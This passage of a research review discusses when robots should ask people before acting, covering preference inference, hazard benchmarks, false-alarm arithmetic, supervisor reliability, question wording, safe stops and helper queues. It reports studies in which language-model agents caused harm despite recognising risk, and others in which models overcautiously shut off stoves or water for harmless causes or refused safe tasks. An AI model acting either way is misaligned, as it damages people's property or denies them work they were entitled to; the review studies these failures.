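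The method's other weakness is that the robot avoids everything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid even a giant pot of gold. They expect the method to be more useful for deciding what to ask the designer. But a robot tested only in a workshop would be wary of a house's rugs, cats, doormats and skirting boards, so it would have about as many questions as one that follows the strict rule.

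### Clues in the state of the room

A robot may be able to learn what people care about from the state of a room they have been using. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have already been acting in the room for a while when a robot arrives. If a fragile vase in the middle of the floor is still whole, they have probably been walking around it on purpose.

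Their method considers every past that could have led to the room as the robot finds it. If θ is a set of weights a person might have, and s₀ is the state of the room when the robot starts, then

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

and the robot looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely. To take an invented example, suppose careless people have a 5% chance of breaking the vase each time they pass, careful people never break it, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. After 30 passes, the vase would have survived carelessness about 21% of the time, so the chance that the owner is careful rises to 82%. After 100 passes it is over 99%. If nobody ever walks past the vase, it stays at 50%.

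Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided a vase that stood in the person's way, but when the vase was far from any route the person would have taken, the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. The robot did better when it wasn't given the person's starting point, because it considered routes that would have passed the vase.

The method can also show that a change is acceptable. In one room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, so the robot inferred that it could use the other battery to keep the train running. In a similar room, a robot using another method, which penalized every change from the starting state, immediately broke a moving train to stop it from changing position.

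On the errand to the heater, a spotless pale carpet in a busy hallway would be good evidence that the owner minds dirt. A carpet laid yesterday would be very little evidence of that, and a carton just off a lorry is no evidence of what the supervisor wants. Shah and colleagues also gave their robot hand-written features and a correct model of how its world works, so it could not have learned about varnish or the lamp's cord. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned versions. Its method could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator from a single state, which is progress on scale but does not test the method on side effects.

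### Asking a model that has read about carpets

Vision-language models are a more promising source of suspicion because they can in principle help in all three cases. They have learned from a huge amount of text and images that oil stains wool, cords drag things off tables, and damp cardboard gives way, so nobody has to write a feature for each hazard. Researchers have therefore tested how well these models recognize household hazards.

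Many of the tests use words alone or ask for a written verdict. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has 450 hazardous instructions, but Chang and colleagues note that the harm is stated in the instruction itself. The ASIMOV benchmark grades written answers, though *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes it as derived from real images and hospital injury reports. Models can do very well on such tests. Sermanet and colleagues found that a model with a written set of rules agreed with people 95.8% of the time on dilemmas from science fiction. But a written description can reveal the hazard. In Derner's tests of CATWAY, for example, each scene came with text that included the safety rules.

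*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find hazards in pictures while doing chores in a simulated home. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 risks, such as putting an apple on a stained plate or leaving a burner on. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of a set of tasks but only 33.8% safely. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 42.5% safely. It took 90.5% of the precautions due after a risky step, such as turning off the stove, but only 30.3% of those due before one, which is when a robot would need to ask about a side effect.

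These models mostly failed because they didn't notice the hazard. When Lu and colleagues asked them to name the risks before planning, Gemini 2.5 Pro named 65.7% and GPT-4o 53.3%. When the researchers told them exactly which conditions to meet, both met more than 91% of them. With boxes marking the objects in the picture, the share of risks that models named rose by an average of 13.5 percentage points, so part of the problem was seeing the scene.

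### Recognizing a hazard and stopping for it

By late 2026 the best models were much better at recognizing hazards when asked. Chang and colleagues showed twelve models their 91 hazardous scenes and asked whether following the instruction would be a safety risk. Ten of the twelve answered yes more than 87% of the time. The researchers then had the same models control a simulated arm, with the same instructions and no mention of safety.

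| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while in control | Caused harm | Caused harm when the instruction sounded ordinary | Completed the harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 42% | 75% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 37% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% | 46% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 52% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 83% | 69% |

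The fourth column of figures is closest to the carpet case, since nothing in "switch off the heater" hints at damage. Even the best model in the table caused harm in more than a third of that column's trials.

In about half of the harmful trials, neither the thing at risk nor the hazard appeared in the model's notes. This omission was much more common when nothing living was in danger (70%) than when a baby or a kitten was (15–17%). For property damage it was 82%. Models seem to check for harm to babies far more than for damage to laptops, which is a sensible priority but leaves property less protected. In most of its harmful trials, Claude Fable 5.2 instead identified a danger but guarded against the wrong one. For example, it placed medicine beside a baby while taking care not to touch the baby.

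The gap between the first two columns may look larger than it is. Chang and colleagues asked the yes-or-no question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The question also prompts the model to think about risk, and a robot in the middle of a chore gets no such prompt. The team ran models at a low reasoning setting when the setting was adjustable.

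*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but refused in only 18% of 612 trials on a real robot arm. Lack of information doesn't explain the difference, because models given the same list of objects refused one request involving a toaster in 53 of 70 text samples but never when they controlled the arm.

A designer can narrow the gap by prompting the robot to consider possible harm. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder to their prompt that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings, refusals rose from 27% to 37% across all twelve models and harm fell from 37% to 30%. Having models write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. A separate check that asks "could this damage anything?" before each risky step seems more promising, provided the answer isn't always yes.

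### Needless caution, and looking first

Current models often raise false alarms. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of a simulated house with a robot, cameras and connected devices. A smoke alarm might mean a pan about to catch fire, a pan already burning, a resident cooking dinner or a faulty sensor. The models failed 122 of 240 trials. In 42 of those they did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water after a harmless spill, and in 16 they failed to do something it required.

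Three of the models usually shut off the stove or the water within a second, almost always before looking through a camera. The other three always looked first.

| | Shut off the stove or water when the danger was real | Shut it off when the cause was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Three models that usually acted before looking | 18 of 18 | 22 of 24 |
| Three models that looked first | 16 of 18 | 12 of 24 |

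Looking first seems to prevent many needless interventions and miss few real dangers, although the two groups also differ in other ways. Looking took a median of 17 to 25 seconds, while the pan took 170 seconds to catch fire. The models still interrupted half of the harmless situations after looking.

Switching off someone's dinner is itself a side effect, so this kind of caution does more damage than asking a needless question. Milder versions of the problem appear in other tests. ElMallah and colleagues cite one in which the best model flagged 78% of normal household device logs as abnormal, and they report that a safety filter tested on SafeAgentBench also refused many of the benchmark's safe tasks. In IS-Bench, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks, but only 53.8% when told to reason about safety first, and the share it completed safely stayed at 33.8%. But the same instruction raised the share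 Gemini 2.5 Pro completed safely from 42.5% to 52.5%.

A robot that is unsure what an action will do may have to test it. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, had language models plan small experiments before starting a task. In one text simulation, a fault shifted every movement of a robot arm by a fixed amount. With Gemini Flash 2.0, a planner that tested its movements before starting reached the target in 80% of trials, compared with 6% for the best planner that didn't. With GPT-4o the gain was much smaller, from 12% to 22%, and on one of the block-stacking tasks the planner that tested first did worse.

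Those experiments were harmless because the arm was only waving in the air. The home robot could similarly roll over the doormat and check for a mark before it reaches the carpet. The warehouse robot has no equally safe way to test whether a carton will hold, so it has to rely on its camera.

### One warranted question in twelve

As with the damp cartons, most alarms will be false when harm is rare. Suppose 1 action in 500 would cause harm, and a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 actions:

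- 20 are harmful, of which the detector flags 18 and misses 2.
- 9,980 are harmless, of which it flags about 200.

The robot asks about 218 questions and only 18 are warranted, or about 1 in 12. In general, the chance that a flagged action is harmful is

h·t / (h·t + (1 − h)·f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Catching every harmful action would barely improve this, to 1 in 11. Cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to nearly 1 in 2. A second look could do much of that work. If moving the camera cleared nine false alarms in ten and kept 95% of the true ones, the robot would ask about 37 questions, of which 17 would be warranted.

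Under the strict rule, the detector is mainly useful for adding to the list of unknown features. Most additions will be needless, but if the owner's answer continues to apply, the robot asks once about each feature instead of once for each alarm. The robot still has no protection against the two missed harms.

The decision-theoretic rule handles false alarms best. After an alarm, p is about 8.3%. With the earlier values for a supervisor nearby (a benefit of 10 and a penalty of 2 for asking), asking is better than acting whenever the harm is above about 34. So the robot should ask about flagged glassware, where the harm is 200, even though eleven of every twelve questions will be unnecessary. It should ignore an alarm about towels, where the harm is 15. When the detector raises no alarm, p falls to about 1 in 4,900. The robot can then lift glassware without asking, but it should still ask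 before risking a fire with a harm of 20,000.

A robot with a fixed error limit, such as one that uses conformal prediction, again needs a separate limit for flagged actions, because a robot that never asked would be wrong in only 0.2% of all its actions. Collecting the examples is slow, since at these rates it would take about 56,000 actions to get 100 correctly flagged harms.

A supervised robot can respond to an alarm by announcing what it is about to do. Under the earlier values, an attentive person objects in time in 80% of the cases that call for it, and the announcement carries a penalty of 0.5. After an alarm, the robot should then simply act if the harm is below about 18, announce if it is between 18 and about 100, and ask if it is higher. The person watching may also notice some harms that the detector misses.

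Nobody knows whether current models have a false-alarm rate as low as 2% during ordinary chores. Chang and colleagues ran each model 36 times on harmless tasks, using 12 scenes three times each. Gemini 4 Argon completed the task in 33 of the 36 runs, so it refused at most three times, or 8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 different harmless tasks with no false alarms.

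### Harms that nobody put on the list

A more basic limit of all these hazard tests is that someone thought of the hazards beforehand. Chang and colleagues drew 57 candidate types from safety standards and insurance surveys, then kept the 17 that the robot could cause and the simulator could show. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can spot unsafe actions in video, combines hazards listed by a language model with injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o propose the safety principles, then removed risks that were very rare or hard to simulate. The models have probably read about most of these hazards during training. Lavaland comes closer to testing a robot on an unforeseen hazard, since the imaginary designer forgot the lava, but the researchers knew about it and made sure it looked different from grass.

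A better test would freeze the detector first and collect the harms afterwards. People with no connection to its designers could supply them from new insurance claims, repair records and owners' complaints. They would look for cases like the vacuum cleaner that caught a sleeping woman's hair. Researchers would rebuild each case with harmless substitutes for anything valuable, and pair it with a nearly identical scene in which nothing goes wrong. The robot would encounter these scenes during ordinary work and could look again or ask, but nobody would prompt it to consider safety.

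The scenes should come from many homes. ElMallah and colleagues found that the model Gemma took a forbidden action in none of its 40 main trials, which were all in one house, but in 15 of 174 trials in ten other homes. The results should also distinguish missing features from unforeseen effects, because better knowledge of what people value would help with missing features, and better prediction would help with unforeseen effects. About 100 such harms would be enough to measure a 90% catch rate to within six percentage points, and about 3,000 harmless actions would be enough to measure a 2% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

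If the robot in the example caught 30% of these harms instead of 90%, it would miss 14 of the 20 harmful actions, and only 1 in 34 of its questions would be warranted. A designer would then do better to restrict the robot to rooms and tasks that people have already watched it handle than to rely on it to ask.

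## Whether people's answers can be relied on

When a robot correctly suspects that a carton is weak, asking doesn't help if the supervisor approves the action without looking at the carton. Most of the methods described so far, including KnowNo and the strict rule of Zhang and colleagues, assume that the answer is correct.

### A supervisor who says yes too often

The decision-theoretic rule can allow for wrong answers. As before, let p be the probability of harm, H the harm, B the benefit of the task and c the question cost. Suppose the supervisor approves a harmful lift with probability e and never refuses a safe one. Asking is then worth

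(1 − p)B − p · e · (H − B) − c

It beats acting when

p > c / ((1 − e)(H − B))

and it beats abstaining when

p < (B − c) / (B + e(H − B))

With B at 10 and c at 2, the limits for glassware (H = 200) and towels (H = 15) are roughly as follows.

| Share of harmful lifts the supervisor approves | Ask about glassware when p is | Ask about towels when p is |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% to 80% | 40% to 80% |
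| 10% | 1% to 28% | 44% to 76% |
| 50% | 2% to 8% | never |

If the supervisor approves half of the harmful lifts, the lower limit for glassware rises from about 1% to about 2%, and the upper limit falls from 80% to 8%. In the invented warehouse, about 16% of the cartons flagged by the sensitive damp detector were weak. The robot should ask about all the flagged cartons if the supervisor is reliable, but with this supervisor it should leave them all where they are, because asking would lose more than 8 per carton on average.

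Wrong refusals mainly raise the lower limit. If the supervisor catches every weak carton but also refuses a tenth of the sound ones, the lower limit for glassware rises to about 1.6%, and the upper limit stays close to 80%. Near the lower limit almost every carton is sound, so even a small rate of wrong refusals leaves a lot of work undone.

### Asking twice

A robot could guard against mistakes by asking for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, analyse this for a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals. In their model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The robot obeys once it has heard the same order k times in a row, counting the original order and k − 1 confirmations. If the person contradicts the order, the robot starts again. It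 chooses the k that maximizes

γ^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

where γ is slightly below 1, so that delay counts against it. With γ at 0.99, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of a mistake in each answer | Times the robot needs to hear the order |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 20% to 45% | 3 |
| 47% | 2 |
| 49% | 1 |

At a 10% mistake rate, one confirmation lowers the chance that the robot does the wrong thing from 10% to about 1%. As mistakes become more common, the person more often fails to confirm a correct order, and the robot has to start again. At 45%, the person gives three correct answers in a row in only about one round in six. Near 50%, the answers are little better than chance, so the robot does better to obey at once than to keep asking.

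This mathematical result assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. That is reasonable for slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not for a supervisor who hasn't seen the damp patch and will say yes both times. Suppose a carton of glassware has a 5% chance of being weak and the supervisor approves half of the weak ones. Asking once is worth 2.75. Requiring a second yes raises that to about 3.2 if the mistakes are independent, but lowers it to 0.8 if the supervisor repeats the first answer. The robot should therefore change something before it asks again, for example by turning the damp edge towards the supervisor or finding someone else to ask.

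### After a question, people check less

Being asked questions can also make people less careful about what happens next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with a text assistant, not a robot. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three written requirements. Everyone read three recommendations, two of which broke one requirement. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. For example, it might recommend a lock that someone could fit themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive in two weeks when the deadline was one.

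People who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who hadn't. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39%. They also reported noticing fewer of the errors (40%, compared with 50%) and kept more of the faulty paragraphs (66%, compared with 57%), but neither difference was statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted 60% of recommendations with an error on a subject the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere.

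Some of this extra acceptance was reasonable. The recommendations fitted these people's preferences better, and these people also accepted more of the correct ones (76%, compared with 61%). Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because the exchange made the subject feel settled or because they liked the result. Participants also had nothing to lose from a bad choice, so an owner watching a robot near a pale carpet might stay more alert.

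People didn't always object when they noticed a problem, either. Across both groups, participants kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected that something was wrong. A supervisor with a vague doubt about a carton might likewise let the robot go ahead.

These results matter most for a robot that asks questions and also learns from interruptions. In the earlier example of dusty wheels, if an owner who minds would object 80% of the time, one crossing without an objection lowers the chance that the owner minds from 50% to 17%. If answering a question has made the owner less watchful and the 80% drops to 60%, the chance falls only to 29%. The robot should therefore treat silence after a question as weaker evidence that the owner doesn't mind. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant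 run extra checks on the subjects it has asked about. A robot that had asked about its dirty wheels would inspect them again before crossing.

A well-chosen question may also lead people to overestimate the robot. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) describes an experiment in which a robot called Baxter handed people the objects they asked for. It was faster and more accurate when it asked questions only when uncertain than when it always or never asked. It understood only the names of objects, but participants credited it with abilities it didn't have. An owner impressed by a sensible question about the carpet might assume that the robot also knows about the varnish.

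### Questions that suggest willingness

A question can change what people think is acceptable. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people online videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory with two computers. In the first video, viewers learned that one of the computers was running a colleague's experiment. They then rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, and how permissible they thought the robot would consider it.

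Half of the participants then saw a person ask Pepper to inspect "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to knock "the computer" over. In both cases, Pepper asked whether the person meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Participants then rated again how willing they thought the robot was to do the action and how acceptable they found it themselves. Both ratings had risen by about one standard deviation more in the group that saw the request to knock the computer over.

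Jackson and Williams attribute this to the way people interpret questions. Someone who would refuse to knock over either computer has no reason to ask which one, so asking suggests that the robot is willing to knock one over. Robots give this impression by accident because they are programmed to ask as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before checking whether the command is allowed. The experiment doesn't prove that the question caused the effect, because hearing a person make the request so casually could have done the same.

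Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, propose that the robot check every possible meaning of a command before it replies. It simulates each one and discards any that it can't carry out or that would involve something forbidden. What it does next depends on how many are left:

- If several are left, it asks the person to choose among those.
- If one is left, it says that it assumes the person meant that one, and starts.
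- If none are left, it explains why it can't do any of them.

They tested the last case on 80 people, who watched a video of a person telling the robot Pepper to steal "the cash box" when there were two cash boxes. In one version Pepper asked which one, and in the other it said it couldn't steal either because stealing was forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the theft less permissible, the robot more intelligent and its reply more appropriate. Both groups heard the same request, so the request alone can't explain the difference. But the difference may have arisen because the refusal strengthened people's objection to stealing, not because the question weakened it. Jackson and Williams (2022), in the journal version of the same paper, acknowledge that the video with the question ended before Pepper would have refused. They expect that a later refusal would have reduced the difference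 but not removed it.

The main drawback is that the robot acts without waiting for a reply when only one permitted meaning is left. If a person says "get the vase" and the robot may not touch the fragile one, it fetches the plastic one, but the person may have meant a third vase that the robot can't see. Jackson and Williams chose this design to save people time, and suggest asking for confirmation where a wrong guess would do serious damage. People may also like a robot less if it refuses too bluntly.

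For side effects, a bigger limitation is that the check relies on a list of what is forbidden. If nobody has mentioned the carpet, crossing it passes the check, so the robot still has to word its question carefully. It should ask "May I cross the carpet?" rather than "Which side of the carpet should I cross?", which presumes permission.

### Making a question answerable

"May I lift this carton?" is hard to answer well if the supervisor doesn't know why the robot is asking. If the robot instead says "This carton looks damp underneath and may split. Should I lift it or leave it?", the supervisor knows what could go wrong and what the alternative is. *Phrasing Questions* (2009) argues more generally that a robot's question should reveal the beliefs and intentions behind it and make clear what kind of answer the robot needs.

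Some evidence supports adding this kind of context. *Ask The Right Question* (Goodwin, 2012) summarizes two experiments by Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey in which people had limited time for their own task and could ignore a robot's questions. One of the robots was leading people through a building and could ask for help finding a room. The robots had to put a question in context to get a correct answer. People also took more care over their answers when the robot expressed uncertainty, though they didn't seem to be aware of the uncertainty. A robot that says "I'm not sure this will hold" may therefore get a better answer than one that just asks for permission.

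The context a robot gives with its question has to be accurate. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* reports on 100 people who watched a slide show of a theft and then answered questions about it. When a human interviewer's questions mentioned objects that had not been in the scene, people's recall was 40% less accurate. The article presents a robot interviewer as a way to avoid this problem, but a robot that wrongly calls a carton dry could still mislead a busy supervisor. The robot should describe what its camera shows and avoid guessing.

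Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Here's What I've Learned* that the questions that teach a robot the most often seem arbitrary and misleading to people. A robot that has already learned where nearly all the dishes go may ask only about an odd case, and an onlooker may conclude that it has learned very little. The robot could prevent this by briefly stating what it already knows, for example, "I know to keep muddy wheels off the carpet. Is dust all right?"

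*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three types of question. Eighteen people taught the robot Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink, and Simon asked two questions about each skill.

| Type of question | Example | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Label: is this right? | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3.3 seconds |
| Feature: does this aspect matter? | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 7.2 seconds |
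| Demonstration: show me | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 24.1 seconds |

Thirteen of the 18 people thought the feature questions were the smartest, and ten found the label questions easiest to answer, though the difference in ease was not significant. A few people, none of them native English speakers, needed to hear a feature question again. Without those cases, the average time for feature questions was 4.1 seconds. Each type of question was paired with a different skill, which may have affected the comparison.

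For the carpet, a feature question such as "Does it matter if my wheels are dusty?" is more useful than a label question, because the answer applies to later errands. Simon asked label questions by performing the action, but a robot that crosses the carpet and then asks whether that was right has already left dirt on it. The robot could instead show its planned route on a screen, or stop at the edge of the carpet and point.

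Showing the object helps because many features are hard to put into words. In a separate experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask an experimenter about them. They used objects or gestures in 59% of their feature questions, for example by holding up a green circle while asking whether the top one had to be green. A robot can similarly show the supervisor its camera image with the damp patch marked, so that the supervisor judges the carton itself rather than a description.

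People also seem to want few options. In *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, Williams and Scheutz asked 30 people how a robot should respond to "pick up the mug" when there were several mugs. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to name both. With three, only 20% wanted a list, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?" The second wording doesn't show that the robot has understood the request. The study measured what people liked, not how accurately they answered. Still, many side-effect questions have only two sensible options, such as crossing the carpet or going round it.

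### How far a yes extends

When the owner says "yes, cross the carpet", the robot has to decide whether the permission covers only this carpet or every carpet, and whether it lasts beyond today. Even a correct answer can lead to damage if the robot applies it too widely. One of Simon's teachers wrote in the questionnaire, "I said yes, but that would only work for a full box of cereal", a condition Simon never heard. Fifteen of the 18 teachers answered the feature questions with a plain yes or no, and some said afterwards that they had not expected the robot to understand anything longer.

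Cakmak and Thomaz therefore recommend that robots learn to interpret answers such as "sometimes". A robot could also store the conditions of each permission, such as which carpet it covers, how dirty the wheels were, when the owner gave it and how long it lasts. The labels "free" and "locked" can't record these conditions unless the robot has a separate feature for each combination, such as "this carpet, with dusty wheels".

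Under the decision-theoretic rule, if answers are reliable, a robot that already has a yes should ask again when the chance that the person would object in the new case is above the ordinary threshold for asking. With the supervisor nearby, a yes about one damp carton of towels can cover the next unless the chance of an objection is above 40%. For glassware, the threshold is about 1%, so the robot should ask again if the new carton looks even slightly worse.

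The robot could also ask directly how far the owner's permission extends. A short follow-up such as "Is that all right every time my wheels are dusty?" may be better than asking the owner to choose between "this carpet, every carpet or just today". For mild harms, this extra question could prevent many later ones. If the owner is in a hurry, the robot can apply the yes only to the current errand and ask about other cases later.

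### Whose yes counts

The person nearest the robot may not know the answer or have the authority to give it. Young children are the clearest example. *Three and 4 year old childrens response tendencies to various interviewers* (2016) reviews evidence that children of three and four tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. Three-year-olds also answer faster than six-year-olds, which suggests that they say yes impulsively. Adults, however, find yes-or-no questions the easiest kind.

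Suppose the robot estimates a 10% chance of harm. If an adult approves every harmless action but only one in ten harmful ones, a yes from that adult lowers the estimate to about 1%. A yes from a child who agrees to everything leaves it at 10%, so the robot should look for an adult.

The person who gave the order is often convenient to ask, but may give a sensible answer without having the right to decide. A guest who sends the robot to switch off the heater can say whether the room is too warm, but only the owner can accept damage to the carpet. A co-worker is a harder case, because one who packed the carton may know more about its strength than the supervisor does. The robot can ask the co-worker whether the carton is sound, but may still need the supervisor's permission to risk the glassware.

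A household or company could settle much of this in advance by listing who may permit what. Guests might be allowed to approve a little noise, for example, but not dirt on the carpet. When it is safe not to act, the robot could accept a no from anyone, since a mistaken refusal usually means losing only the benefit of the task. It should be stricter about accepting a yes, and a guest should not be able to permit something the owner has forbidden.

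## Whether stopping is safe and someone is there to answer

A robot can accept a no from a guest or a child only if leaving the task undone does little harm. The formulas for the decision-theoretic rule rest on the same assumption, because they give abstaining a value of 0. But a stopped robot takes up space and may be holding something, and the interrupted job can go wrong while it waits.

### When standing still does harm

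If the warehouse robot notices the damp patch only after lifting the carton, stopping to ask leaves the weak cardboard bearing the load until the supervisor replies. A robot that stops in an aisle blocks the people and robots behind it, and one that stops in a doorway may block the way out in a fire. A kitchen robot that stops stirring to ask leaves the pan on the heat. In ElMallah and colleagues' simulated house, the pan would catch fire in just under three minutes. The observer in the mock factory made the robot wait about that long when someone was busy.

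The earlier glassware values (a benefit of 10, a harm of 200 and a penalty of 2 for asking) show how much this can matter. Suppose the carton in the gripper has a 10% chance of being weak. A weak carton splits half the time if the robot holds it up while waiting, but only 5% of the time if the robot lowers it at once. Lowering it also adds a delay penalty of 0.5.

| What the robot does | Average value |
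|---|---|
| Carries on with the lift | −10 |
| Asks while holding the carton in the air | −3 |
| Lowers the carton and gives up | −1.5 |
| Lowers the carton, then asks | 5.5 |

Asking with the carton in the air is worse than giving up, although asking from the floor is the best choice.

### Reaching a stable state first

The usual remedy is to reach a stable state and ask from there. A state is stable if the robot can stay in it for as long as an answer might take without anything getting worse. The warehouse robot lowers its carton onto the pallet, a robot in an aisle pulls into a bay, and a kitchen robot turns off the heat, which the cook can turn back on.

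The retreat can also do damage. A robot that backs out of a doorway to clear the exit may back onto the pale carpet. To prevent this, a robot following the strict rule could accept a plan only if, after every step, it could still reach a stable state without changing any locked or unknown feature. It would then refuse to carry a hot pan down a long hall with nowhere to set it down. Asking before picking anything up is simpler because the robot is usually already in a stable state, but the robot has to notice the problem by then.

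The robot also needs a default for when nobody replies. In most stable states, it can leave the task undone and report this. But some states are stable only for a while. Frozen food thaws on a pallet, and a heater left on all night may be a worse problem than a dirty carpet. In those cases, the robot should work out before it asks how long it can wait and what it will do if no answer comes in time.

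### What safety standards require of a stop

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate safety standards for several kinds of robot. *Industrial trucks* (ISO, 2023) covers driverless vehicles in warehouses and factories. Under this standard, a protective device, such as a scanner that detects a person in the way, triggers a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop by hand. A robot that pauses to ask about a damp carton is making neither kind of stop, but some of the standard's requirements still apply to it.

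The most relevant requirement is that the vehicle must keep its load in position in every operating mode, including during an emergency or protective stop, according to *ISO 3691-4:2023*, the American National Standards Institute's summary of the truck standard. Manufacturers can use clamps or mechanical locks to do this. The brakes must also work when the power fails, and the vehicle must stay stable as it stops.

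The relevant standard for robot arms is ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers industrial robots and counts warehouses as industrial sites. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that a protective stop is mandatory and must end every hazardous function the protective device is meant to control. The standard also requires a normal stop, for occasions such as the end of a shift. The robot should make this stop safely, for example without unintentionally releasing its load. Of the three kinds of stop, the normal stop is the closest to a pause for a question. Since September 2026, European manufacturers who follow the standard can presume that they meet the EU safety requirements it covers.

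A household robot comes under ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), which applies to personal care robots, including mobile servants. It mainly covers hazards to people, but includes pets and property "where appropriate". The other two standards aren't meant for household robots, and they focus on the safety of people around the machine.

Even this limited coverage of property may disappear. A draft of the replacement standard (ISO, 2024) limits its scope "primarily to human safety", and the scope no longer mentions pets or property. The draft does have sections on stopping, stability while carrying loads, and autonomous decisions. As of mid-2026, the final draft of the replacement, ISO's *Robotics* standard for service robots, was awaiting approval. A more specialized standard is also in preparation, and BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) appeared in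 January.

A rule written to prevent injuries sometimes protects property as well. A vehicle that keeps hold of a carton of glasses protects both the glasses and the feet of anyone standing below. But a gripper could hold a damp carton by squeezing it until the side caves in, and a robot with oil on its wheels can brake as required and still stain the carpet. Designers who want stops that also protect property therefore have to specify them separately.

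The truck standard defines an automatic restart as one that happens without outside input once the cause of the stop has gone. That may suit a vehicle waiting for someone to walk past, but a robot that has stopped to ask should wait for an answer, even if its path is clear.

### How many questions a few helpers can answer

A safe stop does not help much if nobody replies. If 100 warehouse robots each ask two questions an hour, and a helper takes 90 seconds to answer each question, the 200 questions create five hours of work every hour, enough to keep five helpers fully occupied.

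Five helpers would not be enough, because questions come at irregular intervals. When many come at once, a backlog forms, and the helpers can't use earlier idle time to clear it. The closer they are to being fully occupied, the longer they take to clear the backlog, and the more likely another burst of questions is to come before they finish.

The table shows average waits when five helpers share one queue. It uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that questions arrive at random and that answer times vary widely around 90 seconds. It also assumes that robots put doubtful cartons aside and carry on with others, so they keep asking at the same rate.

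| Robots | Share of helpers' time taken up | Average wait before a helper is free |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 11 seconds |
| 80 | 80% | 50 seconds |
| 90 | 90% | 2.3 minutes |
| 95 | 95% | 5.3 minutes |
| 98 | 98% | 14 minutes |

With five helpers and 100 robots, the backlog grows without limit. A sixth helper would bring the average wait down to 53 seconds, and a seventh to 15. Sharing a queue also shortens the wait, which for 80 robots averages 50 seconds when five helpers share them all and would be six minutes if each helper looked after 16 alone.

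Robots that stand still until they get an answer can't build up an endless backlog, because a waiting robot asks no new questions. With 100 robots and five helpers, the average wait would be about a minute and a half, but about nine robots would be out of action at any moment.

The number of helpers needed also depends on how cautious the robots are. If each robot handles 100 cartons an hour, it asks two questions an hour at the high damp threshold from the earlier example and nearly twelve at the low one. Answering the questions at the low threshold would fully occupy 29 helpers.

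Since the robot's delay is part of the question cost, a robot should ask less when the queue is long. Robots that included the expected wait would drop questions about towels first, at the earlier limit of about 3.3, leaving the helpers free to answer questions about glassware, where the limit is 9.5.

### Sharing helpers across a fleet

When several robots need help at once, someone has to decide which gets it first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study this for robots that all run the same policy and also learn from the help they get. They judge an allocation by its return on human effort:

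return = (M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In their experiments, the reward is 1 for each completed task, and one unit of human time is 100 time steps of help. With 10 people and 100 robots, a fleet that completes 4,000 tasks with 100 units of help scores about 4.0. One that completes 5,000 tasks with 200 units scores about 2.5, although it gets more done.

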